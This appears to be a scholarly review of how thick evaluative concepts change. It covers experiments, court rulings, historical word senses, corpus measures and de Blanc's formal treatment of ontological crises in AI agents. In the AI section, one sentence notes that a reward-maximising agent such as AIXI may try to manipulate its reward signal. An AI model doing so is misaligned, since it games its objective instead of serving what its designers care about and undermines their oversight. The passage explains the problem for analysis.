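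The 2026 study also compared thick words with descriptive words that people find equally pleasant or unpleasant, and found that the two kinds still behaved differently. An earlier conference paper, *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022), had found that a word's pleasantness and the words that appear near it in large collections of text both predicted how easily people could cancel its evaluation. It explained thick words partly by automatic associations of this kind. The later result suggests that pleasant or unpleasant associations are not enough to explain how thick words behave. This makes it harder to treat the evaluation in a thick word as only a feeling attached to it, as Stevenson's account of "culture" might suggest.

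### Taking back a reason to act

In *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, Willemsen and Martens tested whether people take thick words to give reasons for action, as Williams thought they do. They told 400 participants that Sally was listing considerations for and against several options and had written, for example, "Doing this would be cruel". The participants rated how far this would count against the option or in its favour, from −4 (against) to 4 (in favour). Negative thick words averaged −2.43 and positive ones 2.39. Descriptive words such as "uncommon" and "ordinary" averaged 1.11, so they were not quite neutral. The results were similar when a friend made the remark to Sally.

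Another 601 people took a cancellation test. In the test sentences, a speaker said, for instance, that what Robin did was cruel, but denied saying that Robin should have acted differently. People did not find this contradictory. Evaluative words had a mean contradiction rating of 3.80, close to the 3.66 for implicatures and far below the 8.01 for entailments. So people seem to find it much easier to take back the advice than the evaluation.

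However, Williams never claimed that the reason had to be decisive. A surgeon in an emergency might have to do something cruel, and a colleague could admit that it was cruel without thinking the surgeon should have acted differently. The statements that participants accepted are compatible with the view that cruelty always counts against an act. Thin words also scored higher on average (4.60) than thick ones (2.99), which fits this reading, because someone who calls an act "wrong" has usually given an overall verdict, while someone who calls it "cruel" may have mentioned only one consideration. To test Williams's claim, experimenters would need to have the speaker say that an act was cruel and deny that its cruelty counted against it at all.

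### Two ways of being an artist

Some words seem to have a description and a value that people can apply separately. In *Dual Character Concepts and the Normative Dimension of Conceptual Representation*, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman (2013) studied words such as "artist" and "scientist". One way to be a scientist is to do scientific work, such as running experiments and analysing data. Another is to be committed to the values that this work is meant to serve, such as an impartial search for the truth.

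Suppose a woman works in a laboratory and competently analyses data, but cares only about her salary and never changes her mind in response to evidence. People will accept that she is a scientist in one sense but, in a deeper sense, isn't a scientist. They can say the reverse about someone who has never worked in a laboratory but approaches everything in a scientific spirit. Similar remarks about a welder sound strange. Knobe, Prasada and Newman asked participants to judge sentences of this kind, and found that they used two criteria for applying a class of words.

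"Courageous" doesn't seem to express a dual character concept. We don't normally say that someone is courageous in one sense because he faces danger, but not in another because facing it serves no value. A dual character concept also differs from a description with an evaluation added. The value in "artist" helps determine who counts as an artist, but only by one of the concept's two criteria, and someone who doesn't care about art can still use the other.

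This may explain why some of Stevenson's persuasive definitions succeed so easily. A critic who says that Pope was no true poet needn't invent a new meaning if "poet" already has a second criterion, which concerns the values behind the writing. He can grant that Pope wrote verse for a living and argue only about those values. A second criterion would also give such a word some stability when its description changes. People in a town that has known only painters and sculptors might call its first photographer an artist because she cares about the same things as the painters and sculptors. They would still have to decide whether she does, and the experiments don't show how they would decide.

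### Judgements that widen when clear cases are rare

None of the experiments so far changed what a word covers. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed that people may widen a category without intending to. Their participants saw a long series of dots, ranging in colour from very purple to very blue, and said whether each one was blue. For some participants, the researchers gradually reduced the share of blue dots from half to 6 per cent. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered money for consistent answers.

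Other participants judged whether faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people started to judge milder faces threatening. In another experiment, people read proposals for scientific studies and decided whether the studies should be allowed. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected ambiguous proposals that they would probably have allowed before.

The last of these experiments is the most relevant to thick concepts, because the judgement had the same practical consequence in the new cases. Participants rejected the additional proposals rather than just putting them in a category. But yes-or-no answers don't show how strongly participants disapproved, so they may have thought the later proposals only just bad enough to reject.

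It is also unclear whether the participants' criterion changed. Väyrynen thinks that context sets the standard for words such as "old" and "selfish", and people could judge dots, faces and proposals in the same way, by comparing each one with those they have seen recently. If so, "unethical" might have meant something like "worse than most of these" throughout the experiment. The participants would then have applied one criterion to a changing series of cases, as a speaker does when she calls first a redwood and then a bumblebee "old".

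To find out, researchers could show people an ambiguous proposal they had allowed at the start alongside a similar one they had rejected at the end. If people then took back the rejection, they had probably drifted without meaning to. If they said they should have rejected both, this would look more like a revision or the discovery of a mistake. The comparison would be a version of Eklund's suggestion to ask which applications people would settle on as they learned more.

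The effect would make moral progress hard to measure. If people in a village stopped beating their dogs, they might begin to call milder treatment cruel because it was now the worst they saw. The children who condemn neglect might be responding to how rarely anyone beats a dog, rather than to any reason for grouping neglect with beating. They could still be right, since the neglected dog still starves, but their sense that neglect obviously belongs with the older cases would be poor evidence that it does.

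### Broader concepts and weaker condemnation

Psychologists call the gradual expansion of concepts such as bullying, trauma and prejudice "concept creep". Haslam, Dakin and colleagues review it in *Harm inflation* (2020). In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (2023), Dakin, McGrath and colleagues studied how this expansion affects the evaluation a concept carries. In five studies, 1,819 American participants learned about a harm from severe, typical examples, from marginal ones, or from a mixture. Two studies concerned workplace bullying, two trauma and one sexual harassment.

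Dakin and colleagues tested two hypotheses. According to the trivialization hypothesis, people who read marginal examples will think the harm less serious than people who read severe ones. According to the threshold shift hypothesis, adding marginal examples to severe ones will lower the rated seriousness by more than averaging would. If people rate severe bullying 8 out of 10 for seriousness and marginal bullying 4, an equal mixture should get about 6. A threshold shift would bring the rating closer to 4, perhaps because people had lowered their standard for how bad something must be to count as bullying.

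Dakin and colleagues report that all five studies supported the trivialization hypothesis but did not consistently support the threshold shift. The trivialization result is fairly robust, since it held for three different harms and the researchers tested two of them twice. It also fits the worry that a word may lose some of its force as its meaning widens. People who widen "cruel" to include neglect mean to keep the full condemnation, but their listeners may come to think of cruelty in general as less serious.

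The experiment only approximates a real extension revision. Participants learned from a few examples in a single session, whereas a community usually widens a word over years and argues about the change. The harms also differ from the philosophers' usual examples. To call an experience traumatic is to say that it was bad for the person who had it, often without blaming anyone, whereas calling someone a bully condemns him. Finally, the result concerns the strength of an evaluation, not its valence, since a person who comes to think bullying is less serious may still think it is bad.

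The result is also ambiguous, because people may think less badly of a harm either because their values have changed or only because the cases they have in mind are milder. Someone who learns that "bullying" covers snide remarks as well as threats can rate bullying as less serious on average while condemning every threat as much as before. The lack of consistent support for a threshold shift fits the second explanation, since people's ratings did not regularly fall by more than the inclusion of milder cases would predict.

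A third possibility is that the word itself has lost some of its power to condemn. A better experiment could separate these three possibilities. Researchers could teach one group a broad meaning of "bullying" and another a narrow one, then ask both about the same severe case, in which a manager threatens a junior colleague every day for a month. Half of each group would read a full description without the word, and the other half would read the same description with the word added. The table shows how the group with the broad meaning should compare with the other group.

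| What has changed | Rating of bullying in general | Severe case, without the word | Severe case, with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average case is milder | Lower | Same | Same |
| The word has lost some of its force | Lower | Same | Lower |
| People care less about this kind of harm | Lower | Lower | Lower |

People who have just read about snide remarks may find a month of threats worse by contrast, much as the participants in Levari's experiments judged each case against the recent ones. This contrast effect could hide a real loss of concern. The researchers might reduce the problem by waiting a few days before asking about the severe case.

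Only the last row describes a change in what people value. In the first row, the evaluation has carried over as well as its users could hope. The parents in the story about the neglected dog condemned people who beat their dogs, and their children may condemn such people just as severely, even if the children think cruelty in general is less serious than their parents did. But the word "cruel" would be less informative. When the parents heard only that a man had been cruel to his dog, they could assume that he had beaten it, whereas their children would have to ask what he did.

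## Historical and corpus records of concepts that changed

Participants in an experiment usually spend a single session with a word, but a community may take generations to revise a concept. Judges, historians and dictionary-makers have left records of some of these slower changes. More recently, researchers have tried to measure them in corpora, which are large searchable collections of text.

### "Cruel" in the Eighth Amendment

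The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which took effect in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Judges have argued for more than a century about whether the ban covers only what people thought cruel in 1791. The dispute is unusually well documented because the judges had to publish their reasons.

In 1910 the US Supreme Court struck down the sentence of Paul Weems, an American official whom a court in the Philippines had given fifteen years of hard labour in chains for falsifying a cash book. Pressbooks' *Evolving Standards of Decency* reports that Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that the ban on cruel and unusual punishment "is not fastened to the obsolete" and may acquire meaning as public opinion becomes more humane.

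The best-known statement of this idea comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trop v. Dulles* (1958). Albert Trop, an army private, deserted for less than a day in 1944. A court-martial sentenced him to three years of hard labour, and he also lost his citizenship under a federal law. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of the five justices who ruled in Trop's favour, held that judges must apply the Eighth Amendment in light of "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society".

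Warren accepted that taking away a man's citizenship does not hurt him physically, but thought it cruel because it destroys his status in organised society. According to *Human Dignity, the Eighth Amendment* (2024), the Court took human dignity to be the idea behind the whole ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Justice Felix Frankfurter pointed out in dissent that the army could have executed a deserter, and asked whether losing one's citizenship could seriously be worse than death.

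Warren's argument resembles the extension of "cruel" from beating a dog to neglecting one. He applied the word to a new kind of harm and justified this by appealing to the point of the older prohibition. *Progression of "Evolving Standards of Decency" in U.S. Supreme Court Decisions* (Matusiak, Vaughn and Del Carmen, 2014) describes how Warren's phrase began as dicta (remarks that do not bind later courts) and became an established principle. Justice William O. Douglas quoted both McKenna and Warren in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), although he noted that earlier decisions had assumed that death itself is not a cruel punishment unless the manner of execution is barbarous.

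In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Court used the principle to reverse its 1989 decision that states could execute people for murders they committed at 16 or 17. Christopher Simmons had committed murder at 17, and Missouri had sentenced him to death. Five of the nine justices held that such executions were cruel and unusual. Justice Anthony Kennedy counted thirty states that no longer permitted them, and added the Court's own judgement that adolescents are less to blame because they are less mature and their characters are still forming.

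Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the majority treated the Constitution's meaning as having changed in fifteen years, without saying that the 1989 decision had been wrong. As an originalist, Scalia thought that the words of the Constitution keep the meaning they had when it was adopted. On his view, the Eighth Amendment forbids what people in 1791 regarded as cruel. The Fifth Amendment, which took effect at the same time, sets rules for trying capital crimes, so they did not regard the death penalty as cruel. The common law of the period even allowed, in theory, the execution of children over seven.

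### Dworkin's concept and conceptions

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answered this kind of argument in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) by distinguishing a concept from people's conceptions of it. Suppose a father tells his children to treat other people fairly, with some examples in mind. If his daughter later persuades him that one of his own business practices is unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it, because he meant fairness and had been wrong about what it requires. In Dworkin's terms, he appealed to the concept of fairness and not to his own conception of it.

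Dworkin thought that the framers of the Eighth Amendment had forbidden cruelty, and that their opinion of hanging was only part of their conception of it. He concluded that later judges must decide for themselves which punishments are cruel. Scalia replied in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) that the Amendment adopted the judgement of cruelty that existed in 1791, not an abstract principle for later generations to develop.

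The table shows what each reading implies about executing people for murders they committed at 17, assuming that such executions really are cruel and that the Court correctly identified the public's standards in both 1989 and 2005.

| Reading | What settles whether a punishment is cruel | In 1989 | In 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin's | What cruelty really is | Cruel | Cruel |
| Evolving standards | What society accepts at the time | Not cruel | Cruel |
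| Originalist | What people accepted in 1791 | Not cruel | Not cruel |

On Dworkin's reading, the concept stayed the same and the judges came to understand it better. An originalist will say the Court replaced one concept with another. The reading in the middle row is harder to classify. Annenberg Classroom's *Court Cites ‘Evolving Standards’ When Death Penalty Imposed* describes the meaning of "cruel and unusual" as changing, whereas Pressbooks describes a change in society's understanding of what is cruel. It may also be that neither changed. If "cruel" in the Amendment has always meant "contrary to present standards", Kennedy applied an old criterion to new facts about the states. The word "unusual" makes this more plausible, because a punishment becomes unusual when states stop using it, whatever anyone thinks of it.

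The court records show that the judges had reasons for extending the ban, so the change was more than drift. But the records don't settle which side is right, because the two sides agree about most of the history and disagree about what determines the meaning of a moral word in a law. Asking the Amendment's drafters might not have helped. They could have said that hanging was not cruel without having considered whether they were banning cruelty or only what they thought cruel.

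The Amendment is also weak evidence that, in ordinary speech, an evaluation can survive a change in its description. Any punishment the Court calls cruel and unusual is unlawful, so the legal condemnation extends automatically to each new case. But if a parent starts to call neglect cruel, other people won't necessarily condemn it.

The Court has since given more weight to the older meaning. In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), a prisoner argued that a lethal injection would cause him great pain because of a rare illness. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, started from the historical meaning of the clause and asked whether the state was adding more pain than it needed to carry out the sentence. He took a similar approach in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), which upheld penalties for camping on public land. Neither decision overruled *Trop* or *Roper*, so the Court applies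 one standard for "cruel and unusual" when it considers a murderer's age and another when it considers how to execute him.

### Thucydides on courage in a civil war

The Athenian historian Thucydides described the civil war that broke out on the island of Corcyra in 427 BC and the similar wars that followed in other Greek cities. In the usual translation, he wrote that people changed the ordinary meanings of words. In his examples, they came to regard reckless daring as courageous loyalty to one's party, and careful delay as disguised cowardice.

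If that translation is right, the partisans had acquired a new concept of courage. Wilson's *‘The Customary Meanings of Words were Changed’* (1982) questions the translation, though every editor and translator he knew of had rendered the sentence in roughly this way. Hogan's *The "axiosis" of Words at Thucydides 3.82.4* (1980) had already argued that it was wrong. The dispute is largely about the Greek word *axiosis*, which translators had taken to mean "meaning" here. Hogan found that its other uses in classical Greek all had to do with worth. Thucydides himself used it for some sailors' estimate of their own abilities and for the reputation of a man chosen to speak at a public funeral. Hogan therefore translates the sentence as saying that people changed the customary estimation of words.

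Hogan also points out that the verb Thucydides used in the examples describes what people thought, not what they said. They could therefore have talked in two ways. Suppose a man leads a night attack on a rival's house without finding out how many people inside are armed. His friends may call the attack courageous, relying on the word's good reputation, which Hogan calls a deceptive use. Or they may admit that the attack was rash and praise him for his rashness, which Hogan calls a realistic use. He finds something similar in Thucydides' account of the politician Cleon, who openly praised ignorance in a speech to the Athenians.

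The realistic use looks like valence revision, because the friends keep the description of rashness and replace blame with praise. The deceptive use keeps the praise in "courageous" and applies it to a new sort of act. That would be extension revision only if the friends had also adopted a new criterion for courage. Hogan notes that a speaker who knows he is misusing a word has not changed its meaning even in his own mind. But he thinks frequent misuse eventually wears away the praise a word carries. People who keep hearing attacks on sleeping households called courageous may stop being impressed by courage, or may at least stop being impressed when something is called courageous.

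The partisans may not have changed any concept either. On Elstein and Hurka's formula, a courageous person accepts danger for the sake of goods that outweigh it. A partisan who thinks nothing matters more than his party's victory will therefore see courage in many acts that Thucydides considered reckless. He and Thucydides could share the concept of courage and disagree only about how much the party matters.

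To decide between these explanations, we would want to know how the man's friends judged an equally careless attack by the other side. If they called it courageous too, they had probably widened their criterion. If they called it reckless, they still had the old criterion and were making an exception for their friends. Thucydides' examples don't settle this. He also reports the partisans' opinions in his own words, since presumably nobody who admired the attack would have called it reckless daring. The passage is good evidence that people began to praise different acts during the civil wars, but it does not show whether their concept of courage changed.

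### "Lewd", from lay to lascivious

The history of "lewd" covers about a thousand years. Bosworth Toller's Anglo-Saxon Dictionary defines the Old English *lǽwede* as lay, not learned, not of the church. World Wide Words describes this early use as neutral. A twelfth-century chronicle uses "learned and lewd" to mean "clergy and laity", and later writers often used the phrase to mean "everyone".

The Middle English Dictionary's entry for *leued* contains well over a hundred dated quotations from later centuries. The examples below come from it, in modern spelling.

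| Sense of "lewd" | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | Chaucer calls himself a "lewd compiler" of other men's astronomy | 1391 |
| Foolish | A character in Chaucer says that men will be "as lewd as geese" | About 1395 |
| Useless | A manuscript of *Piers Plowman* says that chastity without charity is as lewd as an unlit lamp | About 1390 |
| Wicked or unchaste | John Trevisa warns against misusing the sexual organs for a "lewd" pleasure | By 1398 |

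The line from *Piers Plowman* calls a kind of chastity lewd, which would baffle anyone who knew only the modern sense. It comes from the same decade as Trevisa's warning. The sexual sense did not quickly replace the older ones. An English–Latin dictionary of 1440 still defined "lewd" as "not lettered", and another gave "unlettered" in 1483. The King James Bible of 1611 has "certain lewd fellows of the baser sort" where the Greek text refers only to wicked men.

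Sayers (2011), in *'Lewd'*, argues that the variety of senses "lewd" has in Chaucer is evidence against the received view that the word progressed easily from "lay" to "lascivious". The date given to a sense also depends on how modern readers classify each quotation. In *The Canterbury Tales*, the Reeve tells the Miller to stop his "lewed, dronken harlotrye". The Middle English Dictionary lists this under coarse or ill-mannered talk, while other lexicographers have taken it as an early example of the sexual sense.

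Almost nothing about "lewd" lasted except the word. Its description moved from being outside the clergy to ignorance, bad manners, wickedness and finally sexual conduct. Its evaluation went from neutral to contemptuous to condemning. Perhaps this happened because people who could write tended to look down on those who could not, though the quotations don't prove it.

In this case the record supports the conclusion that the word now expresses a new concept, like "meat" in Sawyer's example. A monk who called the villagers lewd in 1120 meant that they were laymen. He was not mistaken about their sexual behaviour, and the use of the word did not change because someone discovered that laymen aren't lewd. But the record does not show one concept gradually turning into the other. English speakers used "lewd" in several senses at once for at least two centuries, and the change may have been mostly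 in how often they used each one.

### Finding evaluation with "truly" and "really"

A corpus may contain millions of sentences, too many for a historian to read, so researchers who use one to study thick concepts need a sign of evaluation that a computer can count. Sentiment dictionaries score each word for how positive or negative it is, but these scores can fail to distinguish approval from pleasantness. One dictionary gives "honest" and "sunny" the same score (0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1), and "rude" the same score as "moldy" (−0.71). Calling a day sunny usually says something pleasant about it without approving of it in the way that calling a person honest does.

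Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, proposed counting how often people put "truly" or "really" before an adjective. They got the idea from dual character concepts such as "scientist", where "a true scientist" emphasises the values behind science. Similarly, "truly courageous" seems to emphasise the praise in "courageous", while "truly sunny" sounds odd.

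They chose 45 adjectives and searched for them in the Corpus of Contemporary American English. The score they gave each adjective is the average of two ratios:

score = ½ × (rate of "truly" ÷ average rate of "truly" + rate of "really" ÷ average rate of "really")

For example, "truly" came before "courageous" 2.74 times in every thousand uses, against an average of about 0.84 for all 45 adjectives, a ratio of 3.28. The rate for "really" was 4.22, against an average of 5.60, a ratio of 0.75. The average of the two ratios is 2.02.

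| Kind of adjective | Number | Examples | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 6 | good, awful | 2.31 |
| Thick, not moral | 10 | beautiful, boring | 1.75 |
| Thick, moral | 10 | honest, cruel | 0.99 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant but not evaluative | 10 | sunny, broken | 0.25 |
| Descriptive | 9 | narrow, wooden | 0.22 |

"Very" did not separate the groups, so the scores don't just reflect how readily people intensify an adjective. Relative to how often each adjective was used, people wrote "very narrow" more often than "very rude". After leaving out two adjectives with extreme scores, Reuter and colleagues used the scores to sort the rest into evaluative and non-evaluative, and 90.7 per cent fell into the expected group.

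The method made four mistakes in 43, classing "rich" and "loud" as evaluative and "friendly" and "cruel" as non-evaluative. The mistake about "cruel" is the most troubling, since people in Willemsen and Reuter's experiment strongly resisted taking back the word's condemnation. The score seems to measure how often people emphasise a word's evaluation rather than whether the word has one. Perhaps speakers rarely need to emphasise that cruelty is bad. The method was also poor at telling thin adjectives from thick ones outside morality, so it is a poor guide to how much description a word contains.

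Reuter and colleagues did not study change over time, but others could calculate the scores for each decade. If "chaste" was ceasing to be praise, "truly chaste" might make up a shrinking share of all uses of "chaste". Researchers would have to compare "chaste" with many other adjectives, because "truly" and "really" may have become more or less common. Even "cruel" scores low, so a low score for "chaste" would not show that it had stopped being evaluative.

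### Haslam's thesis that harm concepts have broadened

The most systematic research on long-term change concerns concept creep. The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that concepts of harm such as bullying had spread in two directions. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of harm, as when people began to use "bullying" for the treatment of adults at work as well as for aggression among schoolchildren. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder harms, as when people began to use "bullying" for acts that were not repeated or intended to hurt.

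Both are candidates for extension revision, since people who broaden "bullying" usually still mean to condemn it. Psychologists have suggested several causes of the broadening. People may have become more sensitive to harm, or serious harms may have become rarer, as in Levari's experiments. Some campaigners may also have broadened the concepts deliberately.

Earlier studies by Haslam, Ekaterina Vylomova and others tested the thesis on articles in academic psychology. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) reports that these studies found horizontal broadening in concepts including addiction, bullying and trauma. The evidence for vertical creep was mixed. To test for it, researchers checked whether the words around a term had become less emotionally intense, and the results differed for anxiety,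 depression, grief, stress and trauma.

### Measuring breadth, sentiment and intensity separately

Linguists have long known that a word's evaluation and its range can change independently. Leonard Bloomfield's 1933 list of types of semantic change includes widening, narrowing, elevation, as when a word for a boy or servant became "knight", and degeneration, as when another word for a boy servant became "knave". Baes, Haslam and Vylomova turned several of these types into three scales: breadth, sentiment and intensity. *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change* (2024) also treats evaluation and breadth as separate scales, but its third scale is for metaphor. In its comparison of two corpora, "heart" was rated narrower, more positive and more metaphorical in one than in the other.

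Baes and colleagues studied the terms "mental health" and "mental illness" from 1970 to 2016, with "perception" as a neutral comparison. They used one corpus of 793,942 abstracts from psychology journals and another of 244,552 general American texts, including novels, newspapers, magazines and television programmes.

The researchers measured sentiment by averaging the ratings of words that appeared within five words of each term. American volunteers had rated these words by how happy or unhappy the words made them feel. In the general corpus, the researchers could do this only from 1990 because the earlier texts contained too few examples.

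To measure breadth, they sampled up to 50 sentences containing the term from each five-year period. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. The more the sentences in a period differed from one another, the higher the breadth score.

One measure of intensity used volunteers' ratings of how calm or agitated words near the term made them feel. The other counted how often adjectives such as "severe" and "serious" came before the term, on the theory that people add them when the term alone has come to suggest something milder.

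| Measure and corpus | Mental health | Mental illness | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, psychology | Fell | Fell | No trend |
| Sentiment, general | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Breadth, psychology | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Breadth, general | Fell | No trend reported | Rose |
| Agitation of nearby words, psychology | Rose | Rose | Rose |

The paper's results and discussion contradict each other about how much agitation the words near both main terms express in the general corpus. In the psychology corpus, writers put words such as "severe" before "mental illness" increasingly often, then less often. The general corpus showed no such trend.

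These results support keeping the measures separate. In the psychology corpus, "mental health" and "mental illness" both came to appear in more varied sentences and among more negative words. Measuring only breadth would have missed the shift toward negative words. In the general corpus, the words around "mental illness" became more positive while those around "mental health" became more negative, a difference that growing tolerance alone would not explain.

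But "perception", which Baes and colleagues chose as a neutral comparison, also changed on nearly every measure. Psychologists may have begun to write about a wider range of subjects, or in a different style, which would have made the sentences around many words more varied. For most measures, the year predicted the scores of the two main terms better than those of "perception", so general trends in writing probably don't explain all of the change in the two terms. To find out how much they explain, researchers would need to compare the two terms with many ordinary words. Baes and colleagues recommend measuring the change in the corpus as a whole.

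### From words to concepts

Researchers can observe a word and the words around it, but they have to infer which concept a writer had in mind. This inference can fail, as "lewd" shows. Fifteenth-century writers used the word for several different concepts, but a researcher who found it in very varied sentences might infer a single broad one. People also already had the word "lechery", which appears in one of the quotations in the Middle English Dictionary, when "lewd" acquired the sense of sexual excess. A researcher who looked only at "lewd" might conclude that they first formed the concept then.

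Measures of sentiment have a particular problem with thick concepts because they combine what writers describe with how they judge it, and a valence revision changes only the judgement. Texts about cruelty mention pain, fear and blood. If a society stopped condemning cruelty, its writers would presumably still mention them, so the words near "cruel" would still make readers unhappy and the sentiment score might hardly change. The score could also change while the evaluation stayed the same. The words around "mental illness" might have become more positive only because newspapers wrote more about treatment and recovery, without anyone thinking differently about people who are ill.

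A measure of a word's breadth may also rise because writers discuss familiar cases in new settings. If reports of men beating their dogs begin to appear in court records and veterinary journals as well as novels, the sentences containing "cruel" will become more varied, even though the word still applies to the same acts.

*Measuring the Semantic Structure and Evolution of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) combines several measures to try to distinguish a changed meaning from a new one in the labels of conspiracy theories. It classes a label as stable if its old associations persist, its old meaning still matches the present one, and its associations still fit together. If the old associations have largely gone and the old meaning no longer matches, it classes the change as replacement by a different idea. If the associations have split into several clusters while the other measures stay low, it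 calls the change fragmentation.

This would be useful for "lewd", which might show fragmentation in 1400 and replacement by 1800. But each category depends on a cut-off, which the paper sets at one standard deviation. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer replacements in the same texts. The method can show that usage has changed a great deal by a stated standard, but not whether the new users could truthfully tell the old ones that they had been wrong. Reformers of "rape" wanted to say this, and the children in the dog story would say it to their parents.

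Researchers could learn more about the concept behind a word such as "cruel" by reading a sample of sentences from each decade and recording what each writer called cruel and whether the writer condemned it. If more and more writers applied the word to neglect and condemned neglect as firmly as beating, that would be good evidence that the condemnation had carried over to the new cases. But few writers say how they would judge cases they have not considered. If a sample from the 1850s did not mention neglected dogs, researchers could not tell whether the writers would have denied that neglect was cruel or had never thought about it.

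## Artificial agents and language models whose concepts change

An artificial agent whose designers have written down its goals is easier to examine than a writer from the 1850s. Its description is a list of states the world might be in, and its evaluation is a number for each state. If the designers replace the list, they have to decide what happens to the numbers.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) sets out this problem formally. An agent's ontology is the set of states and categories its model uses to represent the world. Its utility function assigns each state a number for how good it is, and the agent chooses the actions it expects to lead to the highest numbers. Suppose an agent whose ontology comes from classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent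 can measure its success. If it then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, its utility function no longer refers to anything in the model. The agent may predict the world better, but it can't plan until it has a way to score the new states.

An agent that never changed its ontology would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc thought it would not be very powerful. Programmers cannot always assign new values by hand, because they may not understand an ontology that the agent has learned from experience. Another option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, tries to maximize a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The reward signal is only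 a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

Designers build this kind of agent with an evaluation separate from its description, so we can't learn from it whether "cruel" has separate parts. But it does show that a defender of Separability still has to supply a rule for moving the evaluation when the description changes.

### Mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc worked with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. He wanted a function φ that translates each state of the new model into the old one. The translation can be uncertain, so φ gives each new state a set of probabilities over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities,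 weighted by those probabilities:

utility of new state s = sum, over all old states t, of φ(t given s) × utility of t

The names of the states make no difference to φ. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to doing so. To find such a function, de Blanc used a second one, here called ψ, which translates old states into new ones. He looked for the pair of functions that best meets these conditions:

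1. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts.
2. The same should hold when we start from an old state and go through the new model.
3. Each model should predict the same sensor readings for a translated state as the other model predicts for the original.

He measured the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other. If T stands for a model's predictions about the result of action x, A for its predictions about sensor readings, and 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the quantity to minimise is:

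Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thought it should most plausibly stand at the right end of the longer corridor, though one could just about argue that it should stop one cell short.

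A simple program started from random values for φ and ψ and improved them by small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, and the table shows the best from ten runs. The final column, which is not in de Blanc's example, shows the result of applying his mapping to an agent whose goal was to stand in the third of the four cells.

| New cell | Matching old cell, with probability | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
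|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Cell 3 (1) | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 (1) | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly, partly because a sensor identifies the right end in both models. The other goal carries over less clearly. The agent would go to new cell 4 and treat the middle cell as about half as good, which may not be what its designers wanted. If they chose old cell 3 because it was under a lamp, the lamp might hang over either cell, and the mapping contains no information about lamps.

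De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This holds at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle of the longer corridor. His figures imply that new cell 3 comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours.

He acknowledged that the method is also ad hoc, works only for some kinds of model, and takes too much computation for large ones. It doesn't cover an agent that gets new sensors or a model in which things change continuously. He also raised a more general version of the problem, in which an agent has one model but utilities for only some of its states, and has to extend them to the rest. Since people go through ontological crises too, he suggested studying how they reinterpret their values.

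### A category that splits in two

The numbers in this example are imaginary. A city uses a software agent to plan its animal inspectors' rounds. The agent's model has a category called "cruelty", which covers any case in which an animal suffers because of its owner's conduct, and each case has a value of −10. The designers based this figure on twenty recorded cases, all of them attacks. They thought the attacks were bad because the animals suffered. The suffering lasted five days on average, and they counted each day as −2.

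The city then installs a new model that divides the category into attacks and neglect. It predicts that an attacked animal suffers for five days and a neglected one for fifteen. The designers could carry the old value over in at least three ways:

- The value could follow the label. They call both new categories "cruelty", so an attack and a case of neglect each count −10.
- It could follow the old instances. These were all attacks, so an attack still counts −10 and neglect counts 0.
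- It could follow the reason. At −2 a day, an attack counts −10 and a case of neglect −30.

All three rules give the same value to every case in the city's records, so the records can't be used to choose between them. But the rules lead to different decisions. Suppose the inspectors have time for only one of three plans, and the agent scores each plan by how much harm it prevents.

| Plan | Attacks prevented | Cases of neglect prevented | Score by label | Score by instances | Score by reason |
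|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 40 | **40** | 40 |
| B | 3 | 2 | **50** | 30 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 40 | 0 | **120** |

The agent chooses plan A if the value follows the instances, plan B if it follows the label, and plan C if it follows the reason.

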